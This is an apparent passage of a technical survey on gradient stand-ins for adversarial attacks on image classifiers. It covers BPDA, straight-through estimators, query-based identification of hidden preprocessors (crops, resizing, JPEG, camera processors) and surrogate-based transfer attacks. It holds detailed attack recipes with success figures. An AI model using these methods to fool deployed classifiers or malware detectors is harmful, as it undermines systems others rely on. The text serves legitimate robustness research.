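A rounding stage has J = 0 almost everywhere, so vᵀJv is zero and the condition is uninformative. The attacker's step δ is not infinitely small, however, so the actual change in the stage's output can take the place of the Jacobian. The loss then changes by about

$$v\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

Making a pixel brighter never lowers its rounded level. If δ has the signs of v, each output either moves in the direction of its own derivative or doesn't change, so no term in the sum is negative. The same argument applies to any stage that processes each pixel separately with a non-decreasing function. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020), which is about training rather than attacks, likewise argues that the substitute for a rounding function should be monotone like the function itself.

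This argument holds only to first order in the stage's output. Coarse rounding makes that output change in large jumps, and over a large jump the curvature of the classifier's loss can outweigh the first-order gain.

A small change to the earlier two-pixel rounding example reverses the result. The stage now returns one minus the rounded value, and the loss is still u₁² + 2u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the inverted outputs. At x = (0.62, 0.31) the rounded values are (0.5, 0.25), so the stage outputs (0.5, 0.75) and the loss is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0. The derivatives with respect to the outputs, (2.5, 1.0), are both positive, so the identity approximation brightens both pixels by 0.05, as before. After this step, the stage outputs (0.25, 0.75) and the loss falls to 0.4375. A second step lowers it to 0.3125.

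Over several levels, this stage has a slope of −1. Substituting −I for J gives vᵀJv = −‖v‖², so the attacker moves directly away from the goal, and further steps make things worse. The right substitute for the stage is h(x) = 1 − x, whose Jacobian is −I. With it, the attacker darkens the pixels instead. With a budget of 0.1, the loss stays at 1.0, the highest value any allowed image can reach. With a budget of 0.2, the fourth step lowers the second pixel to 0.11, which rounds to 0, and the loss rises to 1.25.

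*Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* deals with a practical stage of this kind, a solver inside a network. The solver receives a list of costs and returns the lowest-cost solution, such as the shortest route on a map. Raising the cost of a road makes the solver less likely to use it, so the paper replaces the solver's derivative with the negative identity on the backward pass. It proves that, for a linear approximation of the loss and small enough steps, repeated updates eventually reach a better solution if one exists. Until then the solver's output doesn't change, as on the flat stretches of a rounding stage.

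### An error bound for other stand-ins

For a general stand-in with Jacobian Jₕ, the attacker's vector is Jₕᵀv and the true gradient is Jᵀv. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, bound the difference for repeated-update networks like those of Wu Fung and colleagues. In the notation used here, the bound is

$$\|J_h^{\top}v - J^{\top}v\| \;\le\; \|J_h - J\|\,\|v\|$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The error in the gradient is thus at most the error in the Jacobian times the length of the incoming derivative.

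Divide the gradient error by the length of the true gradient and call the result r. If r is below 1, the approximate gradient lies inside a ball around the true one that doesn't reach the origin, and simple geometry gives

$$\cos\theta \;\ge\; \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

An error half as long as the gradient leaves a cosine of at least 0.87. Even an error of 90% leaves at least 0.44.

The bound guarantees a useful direction when r is small, but the direction can also be useful when r is large. For example, a stand-in whose Jacobian is ten times the true one has r = 9, yet its gradient points in exactly the right direction, and PGD's sign step discards the extra length. The bound also requires a true gradient that isn't close to zero. A purifier that removes nearly every change to the image has a Jacobian that shrinks most vectors to almost zero, so r can be huge even though the identity approximation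 still has a positive cosine with the true gradient. For plain rounding, r is undefined.

### Random and systematic error

So far the analysis has covered a single step. Over many steps, the kind of error can matter more than its size. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split an approximate gradient into three parts:

$$\hat G = G + b + n$$

Here n is random noise with an average of zero, and b is a bias, the part that remains after averaging over the noise.

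Suppose the true gradient stays the same for T steps and the noise is independent at each step. The true part of the total movement grows in proportion to T, while the noise partly cancels and grows only like √T. If the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, a single step has a cosine of about 0.1 with the true gradient. After 100 steps the two parts are equally long, and the total movement has a cosine of about 0.71. If the error is instead a fixed bias of the same length at right angles to the gradient, it also grows in proportion to T, and the cosine stays at about 0.1.

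Sign errors also mostly cancel out if they are independent from step to step. If each sign has a 0.6 probability of being right at every step, about 97% of the pixels will have moved the right way on balance after 100 steps, ignoring clipping. If the attack instead gets the same 40% of signs wrong every time, those pixels end up at the wrong edge of the perturbation budget.

True gradients change during an attack, but often slowly. When Ilyas and colleagues followed a black-box attack on ImageNet images, the gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

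Ajalloeian and Stich proved what this means for minimising a smooth function by plain gradient steps. They allow a bias whose squared length is at most m‖G‖² + ζ², so one part scales with the gradient and the other doesn't. For a short enough step size γ, the average squared gradient length over T steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{2F}{T\gamma} + \gamma K\sigma^2 + \zeta^2\right)$$

where F is the initial distance from the lowest possible loss and σ measures the noise. More steps reduce the first term, and a smaller step size reduces the second. Neither affects ζ². If ζ is zero and m is below 1, the method still reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, only more slowly. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) likewise extends guarantees for unbiased gradients to biased ones, provided that the inner product of the average estimate and the true gradient is at least the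 squared length of the true gradient.

A bias larger than the gradient can make the method fail completely. Ajalloeian and Stich describe a function whose slope is 1 everywhere to the right of its central region, and a slope estimate that is always 2 too low. A search that starts there gets an estimated slope of −1 and moves away from the minimum forever, whatever the step size. In an attack, clipping would stop the image at the wrong edge of the budget.

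These theorems apply to PGD only loosely, since they cover neither sign steps nor clipping. The attacker also needs only to change the label, not to maximize the loss, so a permanent error matters only if it stalls the attack before the label changes.

BPDA's error is mostly bias. A deterministic stage gives the same error every time for the same image. With a random stage, EOT averages away the randomness but leaves the mismatch between the stage and its stand-in. Athalye and colleagues said the identity approximation succeeds because its imperfect gradients are good enough when averaged over many iterations. This holds for the part of the error that changes as the image moves. In the rounding stage, for example, the identity understates the effect of a pixel about to cross a jump and overstates it for a pixel in the middle of a level, and pixels pass through both situations. In the inverted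 stage, the error keeps the same direction throughout, so averaging doesn't help.

### What straight-through theory proves

Mathematicians have studied the substitution most closely in training, where engineers use the straight-through estimator for networks with rounded values. Yin and colleagues analysed a network with two layers of weights, separated by neurons that output 0 or 1. They assumed Gaussian inputs, labels produced by a network of the same form, and infinitely many training examples. Averaging over infinitely many inputs smooths out the jumps, so the average loss has a true gradient, which the researchers could compare with the approximate one.

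They compared three stand-ins: the identity, ReLU (zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones), and a clipped ReLU capped at 1. For both versions of ReLU, the average approximate gradient never has a negative inner product with the true gradient. If the step size is small enough and the weights stay away from zero, the loss falls at every step until training settles at a local minimum or a saddle point (a flat point that is not a minimum).

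The identity's inner product with the true gradient is never negative either; in their formulas it is exactly twice that of ReLU. But the identity still fails near some local minima. There the gradient for the second layer's weights shrinks to zero, while the identity's vector for the first layer keeps its length but becomes almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The first-order decrease in the loss vanishes while the curvature term remains, so the loss begins to rise. A non-negative inner product is therefore not enough to make the method converge.

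Experiments on CIFAR-10 supported this. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, with each neuron's output rounded to 4 bits. They reached 91% accuracy with clipped ReLU, 87% with ReLU and 54% with the identity. When they restarted training from the good solutions found with the first two, this time using the identity, the loss rose substantially within 20 passes through the data, even with a tiny step size.

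Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, dropped the assumption of infinite data. They studied a two-layer network with binary weights as well as binary neurons, again with Gaussian inputs and labels from a network of the same form. For n-dimensional data, a number of samples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the correct weights, while their guarantee for the latest weights requires a number proportional to n⁴. With noisy labels, training repeatedly reaches the correct weights exactly and then moves away from them. In their experiments, the method failed on general non-Gaussian data, but normalising the data improved the results.

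*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) does not assume Gaussian data. It analyzes the identity stand-in in a two-layer network with fixed output weights, a loss that stops at a set margin, and all trainable weights starting at zero. If the network is wide enough, every training step is exactly a step of ordinary subgradient descent on another loss, which has no jumps and no false minima. (A subgradient extends the gradient to functions with corners.) The result depends on the zero start, which keeps all the neurons' weights proportional to one another, so the network classifies as a linear model would.

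None of these theorems proves that BPDA works. They concern weights in shallow networks, and those of Yin and Jeong and their colleagues rely on averages over Gaussian data, which an attack on a single image lacks. The closest equivalent in an attack is an average over the randomness of a stage that is itself random. If a stage adds uniform noise one level wide to each pixel and then rounds it, the average output equals the input exactly, provided the pixel isn't near the ends of its range. The identity is then the true derivative of the average output, but if the classifier's loss is curved, the gradient of the average loss can still differ from the one computed with the identity.

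## Standing in for a hidden preprocessing stage

In most deployed image classifiers, the hidden stage is ordinary image processing rather than a defence. A camera's image processor turns sensor readings into a colour photograph, an encoder compresses the photograph into a JPEG, and the classifier's software resizes and crops the image to the fixed size the network accepts. If an attacker controls the sensor readings or the photograph, any changes they make must pass through the later stages before reaching the network.

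### What the stages discard

Each stage turns many inputs into the same output. Cropping a 256-pixel square to its central 224-pixel square removes 23% of the pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each neighbourhood, so shrinking a 1,024-pixel square to 224 pixels discards 95% of the image. At the same ratio, bilinear resizing discards about 81% because it averages four pixels for each output pixel, and bicubic resizing discards about 23% because it combines sixteen.

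JPEG compression loses information differently. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) divides the encoding into five steps: converting the colours, lowering the resolution of the colour channels, splitting the image into blocks, applying the discrete cosine transform, and rounding. The transform rewrites each block as a weighted sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. The last step rounds the weights, and a quality setting determines how heavily.

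*Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes what a camera's processor does. Each sensor pixel typically records only one colour, so the processor fills in the other two. It also adjusts the white balance, removes noise and corrects the tone. Removing the noise can erase an adversarial change.

This most affects attacks that learn from queries. A label-only attack typically makes small random changes to an image and checks whether the label changes. If the preprocessor discards a change, the attacker learns nothing about the classifier from that query. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, a random change of length 1 has a length of only about 0.22 on the pixels that survive. An attacker who spreads changes evenly over the large image therefore needs a change about 4.6 times as long to have the same effect on the classifier.

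### The cost of ignoring one preprocessor

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured this effect on a ResNet-18 classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet images and normally 5,000 queries per image. The attacker sees only labels. They report the average length of the change needed to fool the system (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1), so smaller numbers mean stronger attacks.

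They ran several existing attacks, including HopSkipJump, which estimates a gradient from the labels of random points near the boundary between two classes. Its untargeted version needed an average change of about 3.7 against the classifier alone and 28.5 against the classifier behind a single preprocessor. This increase is the basis for their main claim, that attacks become up to seven times less effective.

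That comparison uses HopSkipJump's default settings with nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels. With a tuned step size, the attack needed 16.5, about 4.5 times the figure for the bare classifier and close to the factor of 4.6 expected from wasted changes alone. For 512-pixel images, the measured factor was about 2.3, as expected. Bilinear resizing from 1,024 pixels still raised the figure by a factor of seven after tuning, but part of that increase comes from the averaging itself, which no attack can avoid.

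More queries don't make up for ignoring the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number from 500 to 50,000 and found that the required change levelled off after about 10,000. An attack that ignored the preprocessor never did as well as one that took it into account.

### Identifying the preprocessor

To take the preprocessor into account, the attacker first has to find out what it is. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

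1. Start from two images to which the target gives different labels. Build a mixture that takes each pixel at random from one image or the other, query it, and replace the original that has the same label. Repeat until the two images differ at one pixel, then keep halving that difference until it is one level out of 255. This takes about 40 queries. Both images now lie so close to the boundary that a further random change will probably push them to the same side.
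2. Choose a candidate preprocessor and change both images in ways that it would erase. The attacker does this offline, by nudging single pixels and keeping only the nudges that leave the candidate's output unchanged.
3. Query the two altered images. If the candidate is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some changes get through and at least one label will probably change.
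4. Repeat until a wrong candidate would have less than a 1% chance of passing, and otherwise try the next one.

If the hidden stage is a crop, the attacker can take a shortcut and find its size by binary search. Each step alters only the pixels outside a guessed crop. If the guess is too large, those pixels also lie outside the real crop, so the labels stay the same. A guess that is too small tends to change the labels.

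The team tested the method on public ImageNet classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The site lists the preprocessing for most models, so the team could check their answers. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen models. Finding a central crop took 52 queries on average, and finding a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70. An unrestricted search over resizing methods and sizes from 200 to 800 pixels took 632 queries, with a standard deviation of 543. Restricting the search to seven common sizes and two interpolation methods reduced the average to about 49. The attacker needs to make these queries only once per system, not once per image.

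The method can only identify a preprocessor that is on the attacker's list. It suits resizing and compression because developers mostly use a few standard versions of each. If a system has several stages, the attacker can identify them in order, at each step treating the later stages as part of the classifier.

### Avoiding the derivative

The Bypassing Attack, the simpler of the two attacks in *Preprocessors Matter!*, needs no derivative of the preprocessor. The attacker shrinks the image to the classifier's input size, then runs an ordinary label-only attack on the smaller image. The target's resizing step leaves images of that size unchanged, so every query reaches the classifier intact.

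The result is a small adversarial image, but the attacker needs a large one. Resizing is linear, so a matrix M describes it: if x is the large original, the small one is z = Mx. Given a small adversarial image z′, the shortest change to the original that produces it is

$$\delta = M^{+}(z' - z)$$

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the matrix that picks the shortest of the many solutions. If the resizing averages two pixels and the small image must become 0.1 brighter, the formula raises both pixels by 0.1, a change of length 0.14. Raising one pixel by 0.2 would also work but has length 0.2. For cropping, the attacker simply puts the original border back.

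M is also the exact Jacobian of the resizing stage, so even an attacker who backpropagated through it would not need an approximation. However, the formula ignores the valid pixel range and the rounding of pixel values in a saved file.

### Carrying a derivative through the preprocessor

The Bypassing Attack fails for a stage whose output can take only certain values, such as rounding or JPEG compression, because an ordinary attack needs to move the image smoothly. For these stages, Sitawarin and colleagues designed the Biased-Gradient Attack, which works on the original image x. In the notation used earlier, g is the real preprocessor and h a differentiable stand-in. One step runs as follows:

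1. Make B random changes αu₁, …, αu_B to x and run each result through a local copy of the identified preprocessor.
2. Send the processed images to the target. Record φ = 1 for each one that gets a label the attacker wants and φ = −1 for each one that doesn't.
3. Average the directions in which the processed image moved, weighted by φ. This estimates the derivative with respect to the preprocessor's output.
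4. Multiply by the transposed Jacobian of the stand-in to get a direction for x, and update the image.

As a formula,

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\,\frac{g(x+\alpha u_b)-g(x)}{\|g(x+\alpha u_b)-g(x)\|}, \qquad \hat\nabla_x = J_h(x)^{\top}\hat v$$

The estimate is biased towards directions that survive the preprocessor, which gives the attack its name. In its final phase, the attack searches for the image closest to the original whose processed version is near the adversarial one. It does this by gradient descent through the preprocessor, with up to ten more queries to check the label.

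For rounding and JPEG, this attack meets the strict definition of BPDA, although Sitawarin and colleagues don't use the term. Every query passes through the target's real preprocessor, while step 4 uses only the stand-in's derivative. Unlike in the original white-box version, the attacker estimates the classifier's gradient, the other factor in the chain rule, from labels instead of computing it.

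### A known form for rounding

The stand-in comes from earlier work by Shin and Song, who replaced rounding with a cubic formula. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives it as

$$h(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x-\mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3$$

That work uses the formula on both passes and states that this isn't BPDA. The slope is 3u², where u is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. It is zero when x is on a level and reaches 0.75 halfway between two levels, where a small change in x can make the rounded value jump.

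For rounding of individual pixels, the cubic gives PGD the same steps as the identity wherever its slope isn't zero, as the earlier weighted average did. Inside JPEG the cubic and the identity differ, because the rounding applies to pattern weights and each pixel contributes to every pattern in its block. For a greyscale block, the stand-in's Jacobian is

$$J_h = D^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(r_1,\dots,r_{64})\,D$$

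where D is the cosine transform and r₁ to r₆₄ are the slopes used for the 64 roundings. Setting every slope to 1 gives DᵀD, which is the identity matrix. The straight-through estimator inside JPEG is therefore the same as the identity approximation for the whole stage, apart from the colour steps and the final clipping. The cubic formula gives more weight to patterns close to a jump, which can change the signs of the pixel derivatives.

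*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks* compares the cubic rounding formula with another formula on 1,000 ImageNet images. The cubic came closer to real JPEG output at every quality setting. But its slope averages 0.25 over each rounding level, while real rounding averages 1, counting the jumps between levels.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a method for protecting photographs from deepfake training and reports the gradient that reaches the image through JPEG. With ordinary rounding, the gradient was zero at quality settings of 50, 75 and 90. With the straight-through estimator, every pixel received a non-zero derivative, and the gradient's length ranged from about 10⁴ to 10⁹. These measurements don't show whether the gradient points in the right direction.

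### How much effectiveness returns

These results are for untargeted HopSkipJump, with the best settings found for each attack. The attacker already knows the preprocessor, since Sitawarin and colleagues tested identifying it separately.

| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Bypassing | Biased-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Nearest, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
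| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Bilinear, 256 to 224 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | – | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | – | 1.5 |

For cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, knowing the preprocessor recovers essentially all of the attack's lost performance. Bilinear resizing leaves a gap because it averages pixels. To brighten an equal average of four pixels by one level, the attacker has to raise all four by one level, which has twice the L2 norm of raising a single pixel by one level. With unequal weights, the factor is between one and two, and it was measured at 1.7.

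The Bypassing Attack doesn't always beat an attack that ignores the resizing, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that it does. In their table, for bilinear resizing from 256 pixels, it needed a change of size 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the attack that ignored the resizing. The Bypassing Attack looks for the smallest change to the small image, which doesn't necessarily correspond to the smallest change to the large one.

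The informed attacker did better against rounding and JPEG than against the bare classifier. This may be because coarse rounding amplifies a slight push near a jump, as in the earlier two-pixel example. But both results depend heavily on tuning. At default settings, the Biased-Gradient Attack needed 22.2 against JPEG at quality 60, compared with 29.2 for the attack that ignored the compression. The 5,000 queries per image don't include the extra ones a real attacker would need to find good settings.

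The preprocessing stage can also be a neural network. The attack reduced the required change from 24.4 to 10.5 against the denoising network SwinIR, and from 25.1 to 15.8 against one neural compressor. These tests used other image sizes, so the figures aren't comparable with the table. For another compressor, the paper's tables are inconsistent, with a fall from 33.8 to 12.6 in one and from 25.7 to 14.3 in the other. Sitawarin and colleagues quote the larger improvement in their conference slides.

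Most systems apply several preprocessing stages in a row, and results are weaker there. In a targeted test with QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that searches in fewer dimensions, the system resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded them to 8 bits. The Biased-Gradient Attack needed a change of 97.9, compared with 122.4 for the attack that ignored the preprocessing and 19.1 against the classifier alone. With JPEG in place of the rounding, the Biased-Gradient Attack needed 153.7, compared with 283.1 for the attack that ignored the preprocessing. The paper's claim that attacks that account for preprocessing are as effective as attacks on the model alone holds for some single stages, but not for these chains.

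### Learning to imitate a camera's processor

Guessing and checking won't work on a camera's processor, which is usually a proprietary chip with dozens of settings and no public description. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) trains a network to imitate such a processor. The attacker knows the classifier completely and can feed raw sensor images to the processor and see the colour images it produces.

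They collected pairs of raw and processed images and trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to reproduce the processor's output. The training minimised the average absolute difference between the two outputs. They then computed gradients through the trained network and the classifier. The network's output looked much like the real processor's, but attacks based on its gradients often failed.

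Training had matched the stand-in's outputs to those of the real stage, but not its derivatives. Suppose the real stage returns a pixel level x unchanged and the stand-in returns x + sin(2πx/4). The stand-in's output is never wrong by more than one level, but its slope varies between −0.57 and 2.57 instead of staying at 1, so in places it has the wrong sign.

Phan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network around the images they wanted to attack. For each one, they ran PGD on the imitation to make several perturbed versions, put those through the real processor, and added the new pairs to the training data. This improves the slope because the stand-in must now match the real output at neighbouring points. If it is within e of the real output at both x and x + δ, then

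$$\big\|\,[h(x+\delta)-h(x)] - [g(x+\delta)-g(x)]\,\big\| \le 2e$$

In the one-pixel example, if the stand-in matches the hidden stage to within half a level at two points eight levels apart, its average slope between them is off by at most one-eighth.

The team displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and photographed them. They then added the adversarial change to each raw image, using 30 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen target label. The four pipelines shared one ResNet-101 classifier and differed only in the processor. Two used automotive chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two used simple differentiable programs. One program only fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), and the other also smooths the result with a bilateral filter.

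| Attack built for | On Movidius | On ARM | On bilateral filter | On demosaicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

An attack on the intended pipeline counts as successful only if the classifier gives the chosen label, whereas any wrong label counts on the other pipelines. The real gap is therefore wider than the difference between the percentages. The one high transfer rate occurs because a change that works with smoothing also works without it, while a change that works without smoothing often fails once smoothing is applied.

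In the demosaicing row, a simple hand-written stand-in used on both passes in place of the real chip produced a wrong label for about a quarter of the images, whereas the learned stand-ins produced the exact target label for more than 93%.

Phan and colleagues also built attacks meant to work on only one camera pipeline, by adding a penalty for changing the classifier's output on the others. The success rate on the intended pipeline stayed between 92% and 98%, while the rate of wrong labels on the others fell below 5%. A similar attack, whose stand-in also imitated the lens, succeeded about 90% of the time on the intended lens and less than 10% on the other.

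### Where the real processor runs

During PGD, this attack takes both the output and the derivative from the learned stand-in, and the classifier receives only the stand-in's images, so the attack isn't BPDA in the strict sense. The real processor produces the training pairs and the final test results. Phan and colleagues call the method a transfer approach.

Athalye and colleagues had found that using a stand-in on both passes could fail completely against purifiers. It works here because the fine-tuning brings the stand-in's output close to the real one throughout the region that PGD will search. This corrects in advance the errors that a real forward pass would correct at every step. An attacker who can collect the training pairs could also run the real chip at each of the 30 steps and use the stand-in only for the derivative, but the paper reports no such test.

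Li and Chen also use a learned stand-in on both passes, but for a different goal. They alter a raw image so that the finished photograph looks normal at full size but turns into another picture when software shrinks it. To train the stand-in, they ran raw images from a collection of 20,000 photographs through the target, a processor called OpenISP. They then made 100 altered images for the real processor, and all of them produced the intended label after shrinking.

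They didn't need to fine-tune around individual images. Their attack has to reproduce a visible picture, which probably requires a less accurate derivative than exploiting a classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes. The perfect score also leaves out their second requirement, which limits the size of the alteration. With bicubic shrinking, the average alteration exceeded that limit for two of the five target pictures.

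### Training on the wrong preprocessing

An attacker who can neither identify the preprocessor nor observe its output can still guess at it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested such guesses on Magika, a Google network that identifies file types from 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The defender secretly shifts the positions the network reads from. The attacker trains surrogate networks that read from other positions, then uses the adversarial files made against them to attack the defender's network.

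When the surrogate used the same preprocessing as the target and differed only in its random starting point, changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attack on the target itself. Nasr and colleagues report that mismatched positions reduced transfer "significantly", but they only plot the drop and don't state its size. They then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly varied positions and looked for changes that fooled all of them together, and success rose above 90%.

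The large ensemble lets an attacker who doesn't know the preprocessor make up for it with more computation. Sending probe files first to narrow down the positions reduced the number of surrogates needed. This agrees with the finding on image classifiers that it is worth using a modest number of queries to identify the preprocessor.

### Choosing a stand-in

| Stand-in | What the attacker needs | Error that remains |
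|---|---|---|
| Identity | The stage's output at each step | Ignores whatever the stage discards, moves or mixes |
| Known form | A list of candidates and roughly 50 to 630 queries | None for resizing and cropping; smoothed slopes for rounding |
| Learned | Thousands of input–output pairs, plus perturbed pairs near each attacked image | Slope errors that a good output match can hide |

The identity needs no training data and suits stages that return nearly the same image, such as JPEG compression. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) report in *All You Need is RAW* that BPDA left a ResNet-101 classifier behind a JPEG defence with 0.08% accuracy on ImageNet, while their own defence kept 38.85%. Their defence converts each image to an estimated raw sensor image and back, blending the outputs of a learned processor and a conventional one. The 38.85% is hard to interpret because they modified the defence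 for the BPDA test, and a poor stand-in for such a complicated stage would also leave accuracy high.

The identity function can't replace resizing, which changes the number of pixels, or a camera's processor, which turns one value per pixel into three. An attacker can model resizing exactly with a known formula if the system's resizing method is among those they consider. If they choose the wrong method, their changes may fall on pixels that the system discards.

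A learned stand-in can approximate a preprocessing stage that isn't on any list of candidates, but the attacker has to see the stage's output to train it. Someone who owns the same model of camera can do this. A remote service that returns only labels doesn't reveal the processed image, so the attacker can't collect training pairs from it and has to either identify the stage from known candidates or use surrogates trained with many guesses at the stage.

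## Using another model's Jacobian when the whole model is hidden

A remote service usually hides its classifier along with its preprocessing. The attacker then has no exact Jacobian for any part of the system, which acts as a single function F that turns an image x into class scores s. The exact gradient has just two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J_F(x)^{\top} v_F, \qquad v_F = \nabla_s L \;\text{ at }\; s = F(x)$$

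The attacker can compute v_F from the scores but has no access to J_F, which has about 150 million entries for a 224×224 colour image and 1,000 classes. The obvious stand-in for F is another classifier for the same classes, and anyone can download one for a standard task like ImageNet. The identity function can't stand in for F because the 1,000 scores don't have the same shape as the image.

### Scores from the target, Jacobian from a surrogate

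The closest analogue of BPDA keeps v_F and replaces only the Jacobian. With S for the surrogate,

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_S(x)^{\top} v_F$$

The real system runs forward, and the surrogate supplies the derivative. If the target returns probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, v_F is easy to compute. Its entry for each wrong class is the target's probability for that class, and its entry for the true class is that class's probability minus 1. (These are derivatives with respect to the raw scores, before the softmax step that turns them into probabilities, so J_S must also be the Jacobian of the surrogate's raw scores.)

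Suppose the true label is cat, and the target gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then v_F is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If the surrogate gives the same image probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35, its loss derivative is (−0.4, 0.05, 0.35). Both vectors lower the cat score, but the mixed gradient pushes the image mainly towards dog, the target's second most likely class, while the surrogate's own gradient pushes it mainly towards fox.

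A small step along the mixed gradient changes the target's loss in proportion to

$$v_F^{\top}\, J_F\, J_S^{\top}\, v_F$$

This is the earlier condition for the identity approximation, with J_F J_Sᵀ in place of the hidden stage's Jacobian. The condition holds when the two models' gradients for this one combination of class scores are less than 90 degrees apart. The surrogate's gradients for other combinations don't affect it.

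The target's forward pass contributes less to the direction here than it does with one hidden stage, where the attacker still had the classifier's exact Jacobian. Here the surrogate supplies the entire Jacobian from pixels to scores. Attacks that use the margin loss, which is the runner-up class's score minus the top class's score, use even less of the target's output. In that case v_F contains one +1, one −1 and 998 zeros, so the target determines only which two classes' scores the attacker differentiates.

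*Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) uses this mixture in an attack called GFCS. GFCS reads the top two classes from the target's scores and differentiates the surrogate's scores for the same two classes. When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, GFCS switches to a loss computed from the surrogate's probabilities, so the whole gradient comes from the surrogate.

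Taking the whole gradient from the surrogate is more common. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, list twelve earlier attacks, eight of which take gradients from a surrogate in some form. (One of the eight, P-RGF, uses the surrogate's gradient only to bias random probes of the target.) The attacks described below divide the work as follows:

| Attack | Loss derivative from | Jacobian from | What the target's scores decide |
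|---|---|---|---|
| GFCS, any wrong label | Target | Surrogate | The two classes, and which steps to keep |
| GFCS, chosen label | Surrogate | Surrogate | Which steps to keep |
| BASES | Several surrogates | Several surrogates | The weight of each surrogate |
| LeBA | Surrogate | Surrogate | Which steps to keep, and how to retrain the surrogate |
| Transfer attack | Surrogate | Surrogate | Nothing |

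### What a label leaves out

A bare label is equivalent to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for all the others. As long as the target answers correctly, the formula for v_F therefore gives a zero vector. It becomes non-zero only when the label changes, and by then the attack has already succeeded. The margin loss doesn't work either, because it needs the runner-up class, which the label doesn't identify.

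When the whole model is hidden, the attacker has to take the loss derivative from the surrogate as well as the Jacobian. The attacker can still query the model to check whether a finished image works, but can't tell which of two failed images is closer to working. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump avoid this problem by working near the boundary between two classes, but they need many more queries.

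A service that returns only its few highest scores is much more useful. GFCS normally needs only the top two scores for an attack that accepts any wrong label.

### Transfer attacks: the surrogate on both passes

Without queries, the attacker uses the surrogate for everything and follows J_S(x)ᵀv_S, where v_S is computed from the surrogate's own scores. The attacker then has no way to correct the image if the target's loss stops rising. Athalye and colleagues tried the same shortcut on preprocessing stages.

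Two classifiers can agree on almost every ordinary photograph and still have very different gradients. Chen, Huang and colleagues distinguish prediction similarity from gradient similarity and point out that neither guarantees the other. They cite a surrogate, trained without natural images, that had poor accuracy but produced adversarial examples that transferred well.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 preprint by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, measures how little ordinary PGD can transfer. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and tested the resulting images on three other ImageNet classifiers: ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. Any wrong label counted as a success, so to exclude ordinary mistakes they used 500 images that all the classifiers had labelled correctly before the attack.

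| Attack on ResNet-50 | Budget | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4/255 | 100% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 100% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| OPS | 4/255 | 96.4% | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| OPS | 16/255 | 99.8% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 71.9% |

At 4/255, PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on all 500 images but ViT-B on only seven. OPS, which transforms the input while computing the attack, was the best of six methods designed for transfer. It failed on about six in seven images at 4/255. PGD never transferred when the attack had to produce a chosen label, even at 16/255.

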